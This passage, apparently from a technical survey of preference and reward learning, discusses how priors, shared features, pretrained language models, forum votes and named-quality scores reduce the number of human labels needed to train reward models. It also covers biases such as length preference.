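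Predicting individual taste from a shared code remains difficult. *Learning Design Preferences through Design Feature Extraction and Weighted Ensemble* (2024) reduces wheel designs to short lists of features, but also uses other people's preferences to predict what each person will like. *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (Bethi, Jhade and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between individual and average taste, using 477 paintings that five people had rated for beauty and for how much they liked them.

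The researchers compared 11 designed features, such as brightness, symmetry and the density of straight edges, with 2,048 features from ResNet-50. This network had learned to recognise objects through supervised pretraining on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that people had labelled by object, not by preference. The table shows how much of the variation in the average ratings each approach explained.

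| Rating | 11 designed features | 2,048 learned features |
|---|---|---|
| Beauty of abstract paintings | 9% | 39% |
| Liking for abstract paintings | 28% | 28% |
| Beauty of representational paintings | 28% | 34% |
| Liking for representational paintings | 34% | 43% |

The learned features did better in three of the four tests and made almost no difference in the fourth. However, the researchers fitted a linear model to the designed features and a network with several layers to the learned ones. Some of the improvement may come from the more flexible model, and the study doesn't separate the effect of the model from that of the features.

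With the learned features, the correlation between predicted and actual ratings was only 0.26 to 0.40 for one person, compared with 0.56 to 0.67 for the average of all five people. The designed features did worse for one person, at 0.09 to 0.27. Each model trained on about 140 of that person's ratings. The short list of designed features apparently left out so much that the longer list of learned features predicted better even with this little data.

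Bethi and colleagues attribute the weak individual predictions to inconsistent ratings and too little data, and estimate that a good personal model would need orders of magnitude more ratings from each person. ResNet-50 had learned useful features from photographs, but that training could not show what each of the five people liked.

### Creating options to ask about

A generative model can also create new options for a person to judge. Recorded data often lack the cases that would best distinguish two possible rewards, as when Tien and colleagues' training data contained few spoons behind people's heads. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with the trolley problem. If one of the two tracks is usually empty, everyday decisions won't reveal whether someone would divert a train to kill one person instead of several,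 so the system has to invent that case and ask about it.

Their method, ReQueST, first trains a generative model on random behaviour, without involving the user. The model learns which starting states are likely and how each action changes the state. For tasks with images, a VAE reduces each image to a short code, and the system searches among codes instead of pixels. It looks for the imaginary trajectory τ that maximises

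J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where J measures how useful the question would be and p measures how likely the trajectory is under the generative model. If λ is zero, the trajectory may make no sense to the user. If λ is very high, the system shows only ordinary behaviour and learns little.

ReQueST uses four versions of J. The first favours trajectories on which several reward networks disagree. The second favours those with the highest predicted reward, so that the user can reject behaviour that the networks wrongly score highly. The third favours those with the lowest predicted reward, which adds examples of unsafe states to the training data. The fourth favours trajectories unlike any that the user has already judged. The user marks each step as good, neutral or unsafe, which takes more answers per trajectory than a single comparison.

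Because the behaviour is imaginary, the learner can find out that crashing is bad without a car having to crash. Reddy and colleagues tested the method on recognising handwritten digits, a simple navigation task and a racing game with images as input. When the starting conditions changed, agents using its rewards reached at least twice the final performance of those using earlier methods. In the navigation task, the learned reward identified every unsafe state and the agent never entered one. The other methods recognised no unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

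The users in these tests were all simulated, so unclear imaginary scenes did not affect their answers. A real person might struggle to judge a blurred image or an impossible movement. The questions also depend on how well the generative model predicts the consequences of actions. When Lindner and colleagues replaced their simulator with a learned model in 2021, Deep RLSP found rewards and behaviour that did not carry over to the real environment. They had the same problem with a more elaborate model that learned its own encoding of the states.

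## How far can prior knowledge of preferences replace labels?

A prior is what the learner assumes about the reward function before it sees a person's labels, and it can replace anywhere from one label to several hundred. Learners with priors drawn from other people made useful predictions about new users with 4 to 50 labels per user. Priors from other tasks cut the number of labels needed to train simulated robots to about a twentieth. These savings depend on the new person or task resembling the ones behind the prior, and a badly wrong prior increases the number of labels needed.

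### What a prior is worth in labels

Suppose the learner assumes that a person's weight on some feature follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with a standard deviation of s. This prior contains 1/s² units of information about the weight, or 4 units if s is 0.5. As calculated earlier, a comparison adds 1/4 of a unit if the options differ by one unit in that feature and the person is almost undecided. The prior therefore contains as much information about that weight as 16 comparisons. With 400 features and an equally precise prior on each, the priors would together replace 6,400 comparisons.

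The general figure is 4/s² comparisons per weight, so a vague prior with s = 2 is worth a single comparison and a precise one with s = 0.1 is worth 400. With s = 0.5, the best estimate after n comparisons is a weighted average:

estimate = (16 × centre of the prior + n × estimate from the labels alone) / (16 + n)

If the centre of the prior is a distance b from the true weight, the prior biases the estimate by 16b/(16 + n). It also reduces the effect of noise in the labels. The table combines this bias and the remaining noise into a typical error.

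| Comparisons | No prior | b = 0 | b = 0.5 | b = 1 | b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.56 | 1.03 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | 0.063 | 0.062 | 0.063 | 0.064 | 0.070 |

With 16 comparisons, the prior helps if its centre is within about 0.87 of the true weight. If the centre is off by 2, the learner does about as badly after 16 comparisons as it would after four with no prior. More labels gradually correct a misplaced prior, but they cannot correct for a missing feature.

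If the prior matches how the weight varies across people, it is worth exactly 16 comparisons on average. But for the about 8% of people whose weight is more than 0.87 from the centre, a learner with 16 comparisons from each person would estimate the weight better without the prior.

The prior also affects how much a single choice reveals. Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2011), in *Evaluating the inverse decision-making approach to preference learning*, studied how people infer what someone else likes. They gave the value of each kind of candy a Gaussian prior with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, so nearly everyone is assumed to like nearly every candy. If someone who never errs chooses a single candy x over a bag of four other candies, the expected value of x rises from 4 to about 6.7. If she instead chooses a bag of four that includes x over a bag with one other candy, it rises by only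 0.01, because almost anyone would make that choice.

With electric shocks in place of candies, the prior mean is negative and the conclusions reverse. Accepting one shock to avoid four is almost no evidence of how much someone dislikes that particular shock. Jern and colleagues asked 43 students to rank 47 choices between bags of candy by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked candy x. A model with this prior and the usual exponential choice rule predicted the students' average rankings with a mean error of 2.3 places.

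### Features borrowed from other people

A company with many users can learn its prior from the users it already has. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, assume that everyone's reward uses the same features with different weights:

r_h(x) = w_h·φ_θ(x)

where h stands for the person. During training, the learner fits the shared features φ_θ and a separate list of weights for each rater. When a new person arrives, it freezes the features and fits only her weights, which is the small problem that a short hand-crafted list also gives.

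The training data has to identify which labels came from the same rater. If half the raters like long answers and half dislike them, the pooled labels show no preference about length, so training on them does little to make a network measure it. Barreto and colleagues tested this by training features on pooled labels and then fitting weights to each new person, which worked no better than using one reward for everybody.

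Most of their tests used simulated people. Each simulated person liked or disliked each of 13 properties of a chatbot's answer, such as its length or the number of adverbs, which gives 8,192 possible people. The learner was not given these properties and had to learn its own features from about 61,000 pairs of answers, starting with a small pretrained language model. With 32 learned features and ten labels from each of 500 new people, it predicted about 70% of their choices. Near-perfect accuracy was not possible, because ten labels contain at most 10 bits and identifying a person's 13 likes and dislikes takes 13 bits if every combination is equally common. Two language models of the time, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, did no better than chance when given the same ten labels in their prompts.

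Barreto and colleagues also proved a bound that separates the number of raters, m, from the number of labels per rater, n. For a given model, the gap between its error on the training data and its error on the whole population is at most about

√[(2 log(2/δ) / m) × (within / n + between)]

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here "within" is how much the error varies from one label to the next for the same person, and "between" is how much the average error varies from person to person. More labels per rater shrink only the first part. If the two parts are equal, 1,000 raters who give one label each produce a bound less than half as large as 100 raters who give ten each. In practice, a single label says little about a rater's own weights, and recruiting a new rater usually costs more than asking an existing one another question.

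*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses almost the same structure. It learns a few basic rewards, each a combination of 4,096 features from a pretrained reward model. Each person's reward is a weighted average of these basic rewards. The table compares LoRe with a single shared reward fitted to the same features. Both are tested on people who were not in the training data.

| Dataset | New people | Labels from each | Accuracy, shared reward | Accuracy, LoRe |
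|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM (conversations with chatbots) | 643 | About 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |
| Reddit summaries | 20 | 50 | 64.3% | 66.7% |
| PersonalLLM, very diverse tastes | 1,000 (simulated) | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% |
| PersonalLLM, similar tastes | 1,000 (simulated) | 9 | 93.1% | 96.1% |

The PRISM result is the most striking, because it used only four labels and its participants were real people from 75 countries. Two earlier personalisation methods scored below the shared reward on the same new people, although one of them had matched LoRe on the people it was trained on. On the Reddit data, LoRe gained only 2.4 percentage points from 50 labels per person. Those raters were all paid workers judging summaries, and they may have disagreed less about what makes a good one. The gain was 6.2 points when the shared reward had less training data, with 100 labels from each rater instead of 150.

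### Starting points learned from other tasks

A robot's new task may share much of its structure with tasks it has already learned. Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used demonstrations of old tasks to find a good starting point for a reward network. This is a form of meta-learning, in which a system practises learning on many tasks so that it can learn the next one from less data. For each training task, the system

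1. starts from the shared parameters θ;
2. takes a gradient step on a few demonstrations, which gives parameters θ′ for that task;
3. measures how well θ′ explains other demonstrations of the same task;
4. changes θ so that the next θ′ will do better.

Starting from θ and taking only a few steps has much the same effect as using a Gaussian prior centred on θ. Suppose each step closes 10% of the gap between a parameter's current value and the value that best fits the demonstrations. Five steps leave 59% of the gap, as would a prior weighted 1.4 times as heavily as the demonstrations. Twenty steps leave 12%, as would a prior weighted about a seventh as heavily as the demonstrations. Xu and colleagues note that this equivalence is exact only in simple cases and is a coarse approximation for deep networks.

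The method was tested in simulated houses, where a robot had to go to a place or object, or carry an object from one place to another. It was trained on 1,004 tasks and then given five demonstrations of each new task.

| Starting point for the reward network | Success, new tasks in familiar houses | Success, new houses |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 65.4% | 76.5% |
| Ordinary pretraining on the old tasks | 60.8% | 73.3% |
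| Meta-learned | 77.3% | 82.6% |

Ordinary pretraining, which fits a single reward to all the old tasks, did worse than training from scratch. A cup may be the goal in one task and irrelevant in the next, so a reward that averages over the tasks can be a poor starting point. The meta-learned reward had a success rate of only 20.7% in familiar houses before it was given any demonstrations, but it adapted quickly. Most of the improvement came on the harder carrying tasks.

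In a second test, on a simple game map, a network that started from random parameters caught up with one that started from the prior once it had 20 or more demonstrations. The prior still helped when the new tasks used objects absent from training. But every task in both tests had the same form as the training tasks, so these results don't show how the prior would affect a different kind of task.

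Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, applied the same idea to comparisons. They pretrained a reward network on ten tasks for a simulated robot arm and tested it on six others, including closing a window and opening a drawer. Their method solved almost all of the six with a twentieth of the labels used by PEBBLE, an earlier method that learns each task from scratch. Given that few labels, PEBBLE learned nothing useful.

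The pretraining used 25 variations of each of the ten tasks and 6,000 labels per variation, or 1.5 million labels in all. A computer generated them from reward functions that designers had already written for those tasks, so the method reuses designers' work and takes little of the new user's time. PEBBLE needed about 25,000 labels to learn to open a drawer, and a twentieth of that is still 1,250, far more than the hundred or so that Hejna and Sadigh consider reasonable to ask of a person.

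On easier tasks, real people could supply enough labels. Four people each gave 48 answers to teach a simulated arm to reach a target, and all four got better results with the pretrained network than with PEBBLE. Performance began to fall when fewer than about 75% of a person's answers agreed with the true reward. In another test, with computer-generated labels, the system learned to make a simulated cheetah run at 1.5 metres per second from about 100 labels, while PEBBLE did much worse even with 1,000. The ten training speeds ranged from 0.25 to 2.75 metres per second, so the new speed was in the middle of that range.

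The prior was less useful when a person taught the arm to close a door. It biased the arm toward grasping the handle first, as the old tasks had required, although the arm could close the door by slamming into it. PEBBLE, which had no such prior, made more progress here than on the window task, where it failed completely. Hejna and Sadigh expect a network trained from scratch to do better than one that starts from their prior when the new task is very unlike the old ones.

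Ren, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Meta Reinforcement Learning for Preference-based Fast Adaptation*, transfer behaviour instead of a reward. Their system learns from old tasks how to adapt its behaviour. It then asks a person to compare trajectories, choosing the most informative questions it can while allowing for wrong answers. It needed less feedback and tolerated more errors than the methods they compared it with.

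### Knowing how people choose

A more realistic model of how people choose can also make each label more useful, as BEAST did for choices between gambles. Under the Bradley–Terry model, adding a third option never changes the relative popularity of the first two.

Real choices don't always follow this rule. *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model of Preferential Choice* (De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two trips with free coffee, where 70% of people choose Paris and 30% choose London. Adding a third option, the same London trip without coffee, raises the share choosing London with coffee to 40%. Under Bradley–Terry, adding an option can never raise another option's share. A learner using Bradley–Terry would estimate from the first set of choices that Paris is 0.85 units of reward better than London with coffee, and from the second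 that it is at most 0.41 units better, although nobody's liking for either city has changed.

De Peuter and colleagues use a cognitive model in which people have only a rough impression of each option's overall value, compare the options one attribute at a time with some errors, and choose the option that seems best given both. London with coffee clearly beats London without it, which counts as evidence that London with coffee is a good option. Calculating the exact probability of a choice would mean averaging over everything the person might have perceived, so the researchers trained two networks on simulated choices to approximate that probability.

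They compared the model with Bradley–Terry on four sets of human choices. On three of them, the best version of the new model reduced the error in predicting unseen choices by 4% to 7%. On choices between hypothetical cars with 21 attributes, it improved on Bradley–Terry by only about 1% and did worse than another model that learns from data how the available options change people's weights. The researchers suspect they had too few sets of cars to train their networks properly.

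The new model improved the inferred reward much more than it improved prediction. In one dataset, people had said which of two voting districts looked more compact, and separate groups had ranked whole sets of districts. The basic version of the model predicted the pairwise choices only about 2% better than Bradley–Terry, but its inferred reward ordered about 81% of district pairs the same way as the separate rankings, compared with 58% for Bradley–Terry. The researchers found that a prior on their choice model's parameters was essential for inferring a sensible reward, so some of this gain may come from that prior.

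They also replayed the recorded answers of 75 people who had judged the value of rental properties, with the learner choosing 25 questions for each person. The new model predicted the remaining answers better than Bradley–Terry from the first question on. But the experiment's designers had chosen the properties to produce as many of these context effects as possible, so the advantage might be smaller with everyday questions.

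### When people don't notice the difference

A wrong assumption about choice can mislead the learner even if most people answer every question correctly. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, considers people who have little time or attention for each comparison. The log-odds of choosing A over B become

log-odds = default + attention × [r(A) − r(B)]

where the default covers habits such as favouring the first answer shown or the better formatted one. When people split evenly between two answers, the answers may be about equally good. Alternatively, one may be much worse in a way that is hard to spot, such as a subtle factual error. Bradley–Terry treats both cases as a small difference in reward.

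The next table gives numbers for Xing's main example. Answers A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and there is no default.

| Pair | True difference in reward | Attention | Chance of choosing the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.2 | 55% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.1 | 55% |
| B and C | 1 | 1.0 | 73% |

The majority is right about every pair. But if people compare each pair equally often, Bradley–Terry ranks the answers by their overall share of wins, which is 55% for A, 59% for B and 36% for C, so it puts B first. B wins more often than A because people easily notice that B is better than C, but hardly notice what is wrong with C when they compare it with A. More labels of the same kind don't fix this, just as they don't fix a missing feature.

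The information in a label is also proportional to the square of attention, so a learner needs about 25 times as many labels when attention is 0.2 as when it is 1. The learner cannot work out how attentive people were from the labels alone, because halving attention and doubling the difference in reward gives exactly the same choices. In a separate dataset of visual judgements, Xing found that response times carried information about the size of a difference that the choices did not.

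In votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers, Xing found patterns that no single Bradley–Terry reward can explain and that were too large to be chance. Uneven attention would produce such patterns, but so could pooling the votes of people with different tastes. The result therefore doesn't establish why a single reward doesn't fit these votes.

### Who loses when the prior fits the majority

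Barreto and colleagues describe a question on which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other. A system with one shared reward can always give the majority's answer, but then 49% of people never get the answer they prefer. If it mixes the answers in proportion to their popularity, everyone gets the answer they don't prefer about half the time. Personal weights solve this if the shared features capture what people disagree about. In Bose and colleagues' simulations, the advantage of personal weights over a shared reward grew from 3 percentage points when tastes were similar to about 7 when they were very diverse.

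People with rare tastes may not benefit, because the features come from whoever supplied the training labels. If 1% of people care about something that nobody else does, the 643 PRISM participants in the training data would include about six of them. Each would give fewer than four labels, for a total of about 25 from which to learn the missing feature. The 20 Reddit raters would have an 82% chance of including none of these people. A new user with the same taste cannot make up for this with more labels, because her labels adjust only her weights on the existing features.

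LoRe also requires that its weights not be negative. If one of the basic rewards favours long answers, the lowest weight it can have for a person who dislikes them is zero. Representing that dislike requires another basic reward that favours short answers, which the system will learn only if enough people in the training data wanted short answers. Barreto and colleagues allow negative weights, so a single feature for length can represent both preferences.

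There is little direct evidence about how well the method works for unusual users. Both studies report accuracy averaged over all new users, and an average of 71% could include a minority for whom the method does no better than guessing. The simulated new users also came from the same distribution as the simulated raters. In one test, Barreto and colleagues used reward models trained on real people's preferences as stand-ins for users, and left each one out in turn. But they kept only the questions on which at least three of the eight or ten models disagreed with the majority, so the test excluded every question on which only one model disagreed.

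A developer could check whether the prior suits a particular person by holding back some of her labels and testing how well the fitted reward predicts them. But this check takes more labels than the prior is supposed to require. If she gives ten labels and the developer holds back five, the measured accuracy will typically be off by about 20 percentage points.

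## What do pretrained language models change?

A pretrained language model has already learned to compute thousands of features of a text before it is trained on any preference labels. The labels are then needed mainly to determine which of those features people care about, so a few thousand comparisons are much more useful than if the features had to be learned from them too. But a reward model built this way can also learn shortcuts, such as favouring long answers. Some developers therefore have a language model score answers on a short list of named qualities, and use the preference labels only to fit the weights on those scores.

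### From predicting words to scoring answers

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each token, its layers turn everything read so far into a long list of numbers called the hidden state. An output layer then converts that list into a score for every possible next token. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, describe the usual way to turn such a model into a reward model:

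1. The developer replaces the output layer with one that produces a single number, w·h, where h is the hidden state and w is a list of weights.
2. The network reads a question followed by one answer. The value of w·h at the last token is that answer's reward, r.
3. The network scores the other answer in the same way.
4. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce log(1 + exp(r_rejected − r_chosen)), averaged over many comparisons.

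The formula in the last step is the negative log of the Bradley–Terry probability of the person's choice. It equals 0.47 if the chosen answer scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.7, and 0.97 if the scores are swapped.

A pretrained language model's hidden state takes the place of φ(x), the list of features. To predict the next word well, the network has to keep track of the topic, the tone and whether the argument so far makes sense. These also affect whether people like an answer.

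### One layer or the whole network

The developer can freeze the pretrained network and fit only w. Pukdee and colleagues tested this on four chatbot datasets and reached up to 82% accuracy with 10,000 comparisons, only two or three for each of roughly 4,000 features. As with Bayesian REX, the reward could rank options well even though most of its individual weights must have been very uncertain.

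Developers of chatbots more often update the whole network, so that the labels can also change the features. This helps when the hidden state contains a useful quality in a form that a weighted sum can't extract. Fitting billions of parameters to the labels wouldn't work from a random start, but training starts from the pretrained values and changes them only slightly. Wang and colleagues, for example, used a learning rate of 0.000003 and went through their data once. The starting point acts as a prior, as it did for the gamble networks pretrained on BEAST's predictions.

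A third option is to keep the network frozen but add several layers on top. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared this with adding a single layer. Both used the 3,584-number hidden state of a frozen 7-billion-parameter model to judge possible next steps in competition maths problems. Each step's label was based on how often attempts that continued from it reached the right answer. The learned scores then guided a search for solutions to 100 new problems.

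| Layers on top of the frozen network | Solved, fitted to numerical labels | Solved, fitted to comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| One (linear) | 15% | 16% |
| Two | 10% | 13% |

The single layer did better both times, but with 100 problems, even a gap of 5 percentage points is only about one standard error. Each figure also comes from one run of the search, and the labels did not come from people. At most, this suggests that extra layers are unnecessary when the frozen features are good.

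In a larger test, Lee and colleagues fitted linear rewards to another frozen model's features, using numerical ratings that existing reward models had given to answers. With 64 or more rated answers per question, learning from the differences between ratings led to better choices than learning from the ratings themselves. With 512, it reduced the loss from choosing a worse answer than the best available by 10% to 24%. Some questions get high ratings whatever the answer, and taking differences cancels that effect. A person's comparison of two answers to the same question cancels it automatically.

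### Forum votes as pretraining

Developers can use judgements that people have already made for other reasons before collecting their own preference labels. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) tested this by training language models on millions of comparison pairs from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, then fine-tuning them on smaller datasets about summaries, common sense and ethics.

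With 500 comparisons for fine-tuning, the extra stage clearly improved accuracy for models with more than about a billion parameters, but it didn't seem to help smaller ones. With 5,000 comparisons, it still helped the large models, though less.

The researchers also found that, before fine-tuning, training the models to classify each text in a pair separately as good or bad worked better than training them to rank the pair by forum votes. On average, this added 5 percentage points of accuracy with 500 fine-tuning comparisons and 2 points with 5,000. They suggest that a model trained on one detailed ranking has to unlearn parts of it when the new task ranks things differently. Hejna and Sadigh's robot had a similar problem when its prior made it reach for the door handle.

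In 2025, Wang and colleagues extended the idea to 15 million pairs of Stack Exchange answers and to models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They treated the answer with more net votes in each pair as the preferred one. They fine-tuned the models on three preference datasets, with and without first training them on the Stack Exchange pairs. The table gives the accuracy of the largest model.

| Test | 7,000 labels, without / with forum stage | 100,000 labels, without / with | 800,000 labels, without / with |
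|---|---|---|---|
| People's votes on chatbot answers | 64.8% / 66.7% | 65.1% / 66.9% | 68.1% / 68.9% |
| Correct maths answers | 69.9% / 77.2% | 72.8% / 78.2% | 79.4% / 83.0% |
| Correct code | 70.5% / 78.8% | 75.0% / 79.5% | 82.3% / 82.4% |
| Well-written answers with a serious flaw | 83.1% / 89.8% | 87.3% / 88.1% | 87.9% / 87.5% |

Without the forum stage, the model with 100,000 labels beat the one with 7,000 on 13 of the study's 18 accuracy tests. When only the model with 7,000 labels had the forum stage, it won 16 of the 18. On most tests, then, adding the forum stage helped more than adding 93,000 labels. The model with 800,000 labels and no forum stage still beat the model with 7,000 labels and the forum stage on 11 of the 18, so adding 793,000 labels helped more than the forum stage on most tests.

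The three datasets differ in quality as well as size, so these columns don't isolate the effect of having more labels. Trained annotators produced the smallest dataset, while the labels in the middle one, UltraFeedback, come from ratings by GPT-4.

The benefit also depended on what the test measured. With more forum data, models of every size got better at spotting answers with deliberate flaws, but only the largest improved consistently on maths, code and factual knowledge, and none improved steadily at predicting opinions. People disagree about what makes an answer good, so a model can get much better at predicting average forum taste without getting better at predicting what a particular group of raters prefers.

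### More labels or cleaner ones

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) provide a clearer test of data quantity against quality in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They gathered 40 million comparisons from more than 40 public sources and selected 26 million for training.

In the first stage, people checked some of the comparisons under strict rules, and the researchers tested the current reward model on those. For each comparison the model got wrong, they retrieved up to eight similar unchecked ones for language models to label. If the model gave the right answer a probability of 70%, they retrieved three. The language models saw similar human-checked examples before labelling each comparison. The process ran eight times and produced about a million comparisons.

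In the second stage, the researchers processed the rest without further human checks. They kept a comparison if its label matched the reward model's prediction, and sent many of the others to language models. This could reinforce the reward model's mistakes. To reduce this risk, they also filtered comparisons with a second reward model trained only on human-checked labels.

In tests with an early version of the dataset, adding 12 million unselected comparisons did not improve on the researchers' initial reward model, whereas adding selected ones steadily raised accuracy. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 290,000 selected comparisons had a higher average score than the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. Results improved further when the researchers also trained on comparisons whose labels the checks had marked as wrong, after reversing those labels.

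The researchers also tested what makes a human check useful by giving annotators different amounts of help and training a reward model on each set of labels.

| What the annotators had | Average score |
|---|---|
| (Reward model before the new labels) | 71.0 |
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 |
| Also notes on what a good answer needs | 72.1 |
| Also search engines, language models and other tools | 74.2 |

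The first gain, 0.4 points, may not be a real improvement, because the batches of comparisons in this test could already differ by up to 0.6 points. The larger gain came when annotators looked up facts and had code run to see whether it worked. A cleaner label therefore probably takes more of a person's time, so counting labels understates the human effort behind the best results. Labels from language models alone added only 0.1 points in a related test.

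The pretrained network still mattered a great deal. Trained on the same 26 million comparisons, a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters averaged 70.9 over seven benchmarks, a Qwen3 model with 8 billion averaged 79.3, and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion averaged 85.8. The best earlier open model had averaged 73.8.

Benchmark scores are an imperfect guide to how useful a reward model is. Liu and colleagues found that models scoring above 90 on RewardBench, which had become the standard test, didn't reliably do better on newer tests than models scoring about 80. Sixteen of the top 20 models on RewardBench shared a base model or had been trained on very similar data.

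### Pretraining a reward model without judgements

Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, pretrained a reward model with no preference labels at all. Their method, POLAR, teaches a network to recognise whether two pieces of text came from the same language model:

1. Take the opening of a document and choose two language models at random from a pool of 184 models and training checkpoints.
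2. Have the first model write two continuations and the second model write one.
3. Use one of the first model's continuations as a reference. Train the network to give the first model's other continuation a higher score than the second model's.

Telling models apart requires features for style, accuracy and reasoning, but it doesn't show which of those features people prefer. To learn that, the researchers collected human rankings of three answers to the same question. They used the best answer as the reference and trained the network to score the second-best above the worst.

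In a test of this kind, the POLAR model with 7 billion parameters was right on 81.0% of science and maths questions, compared with 54.8% for leading reward models. However, pretraining may explain little of that gap. A version with the same fine-tuning but no POLAR pretraining also did well at predicting preferences. The other reward models had never learned to use a reference answer, although the researchers tried adding one to their prompts.

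Pretraining made a clearer difference when the researchers used the rewards to train a chatbot. The table shows the chatbot's average score on 20 benchmarks, which was 56.5 before this training.

| Reward model | 1.8 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Human rankings only | 57.6 | 59.7 |
| Human rankings and reference answers | 59.5 | 60.8 |
| The same, with POLAR pretraining | 62.6 | 63.2 |

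At both sizes, pretraining added more than the reference answers did. This fits Tien and colleagues' finding that two reward networks can predict preferences about equally well and still lead to very different behaviour. The better reward requires someone to write or choose a good reference answer for every question used in training.

More computing power improved POLAR predictably but slowly. In models with up to a billion parameters, the error on new text (the same logistic loss as before) fell in proportion to C^(−0.0342), where C is the amount of computation, so ten times as much computation reduces the error by about 8%. The error measures how well the network tells language models apart, so this reduction can't be converted directly into a number of preference labels saved.

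### A taste for length

Longer answers are often better because they contain more information. A reward model can learn to favour length long before it learns to recognise the information. Early in training, the reward models of Wang and colleagues correctly predicted people's preferences 82% of the time when people preferred the longer answer, but only 57% when they preferred the shorter one.

Suppose people prefer the longer answer in 60% of pairs. A model with these accuracies picks the longer answer in 82% of those pairs and 43% of the others, which is about 66% of all pairs (0.6 × 82% + 0.4 × 43%). Its overall accuracy is 72%. If it were right 72% of the time on both kinds of pair, it would pick the longer answer in only 54% of all pairs. The early model therefore overstates how often people prefer longer answers, although its overall accuracy looks respectable.

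Further training mostly corrected this reliance on length. Accuracy on pairs where the shorter answer won kept rising, roughly with the logarithm of the amount of data, while accuracy on the other pairs stayed about the same. Larger models also depended less on length. A model learns to use features other than length from the minority of pairs where the shorter answer won, so a dataset needs enough of them.

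RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the style of answers while keeping their content, shows how strong the bias can be. The answer with the more elaborate style is correct in the easy version and wrong in the hard version.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier Skywork model, 27 billion parameters | 88.9% | 71.9% | 42.1% |
| INF-ORM, 70 billion | 92.1% | 80.0% | 54.0% |
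| Skywork-Reward-V2, 0.6 billion | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion (Qwen3) | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion (Llama 3.1) | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |

On the hard version, the first model did worse than guessing. The last three models learned from the same comparisons, so cleaner labels were not enough for the smallest network. With a better pretrained network, those labels nearly removed the bias.

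A researcher can also correct for style when testing a reward model. Wang and colleagues did so by adding a few designed features to the learned reward:

adjusted difference = α × (difference in reward) + β · (differences in style)

The style features are the answer's length and its numbers of lists, headings and bold passages. For each feature, the researchers calculate the difference as (A − B) / (A + B), then normalise it. If A has 300 tokens and B has 200, the length difference is 0.2 before normalisation. They fit α and the four weights in β to the test labels, so that every reward model gets the same help in matching the raters' style preferences. The earlier table of results with and without forum votes already includes this correction.

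The correction made little difference on labels from trained experts but a substantial one on public votes and GPT-4's judgements. Those raters may have used length as a shortcut or really preferred fuller answers, and we can't tell which from the labels alone. The researchers' own models chose shorter answers as their training on forum data continued, which lowered their scores on a test that favoured long answers.

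### Naming the qualities again

A language model can measure features that a designer can describe but can't write a formula for. For example, it can read an answer and score it from 0 to 10 on how well it "answers the question that was asked". *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs* (Go, Korbak and colleagues, 2023) builds a reward from such scores. A language model rates each answer on a list of qualities, such as helpfulness and readability, and logistic regression on preference labels fits one weight for each quality.

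This brings back the short list of features, which needs few labels. At a hundred comparisons per weight, as in the earlier example with four features, ten qualities need 1,000 comparisons, while 3,584 hidden-state features would need about 360,000. Go and colleagues found that their rewards generalised better than those of standard reward models and held up better when a system searched hard for high-scoring answers. When the reward depends on only a few scores, the system has fewer accidental features to exploit.

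A language model's scores can reflect its biases. Suppose the reward is 0.6 × helpfulness + 0.4 × accuracy. A short answer deserves 8 on both, and a long one deserves 7.5 on both, but the language model adds a point to each of the long answer's scores because of its length. The long answer then gets a reward of 8.5, and the short one gets 8. No positive weights can fix this, because the long answer now scores higher on both features.

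A designer who suspects the problem can add length as a separate feature. If being long has a weight of −1, the long answer's reward falls to 7.5, as it should. A model can learn this weight from preference labels if enough of them favour short answers. The same correction would be much harder to make by hand in a network whose features are unnamed.

ArmoRM, a reward model that Wang, Xiong and colleagues released in 2024, uses a pretrained network's features to predict a separate rating for each of several named qualities, such as honesty or safety. A small network then weights the ratings based on the question. Its developers also adjusted the ratings to remove their correlation with verbosity. This design doesn't reduce the total number of labels needed, because the model requires many answers that people or language models have already rated on each quality.

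Naming the qualities also didn't make ArmoRM especially robust. Liu and colleagues found that it scored 80.4% on the easy version of RM-Bench and 55.8% on the hard one. It did better than several unstructured reward models but worse than InternLM2, an unstructured model with 20 billion parameters, which scored 62.8% on the hard version. Across all seven benchmarks, ArmoRM averaged 67.4, slightly below the 69.1 of an unstructured Skywork model of the same size. These models learned from different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of naming the qualities.

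### Different lists for different questions

A fixed list of features can miss what matters for a particular question. A good answer about chest pain should mention when to call an ambulance, but that feature would be useless for judging a poem. Rubric-based rewards therefore give each question its own checklist. A language model checks the answer against each item, and the reward is often a weighted share of the items it satisfies. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal and colleagues, 2025) used such checklists to train language models on medical and scientific questions.

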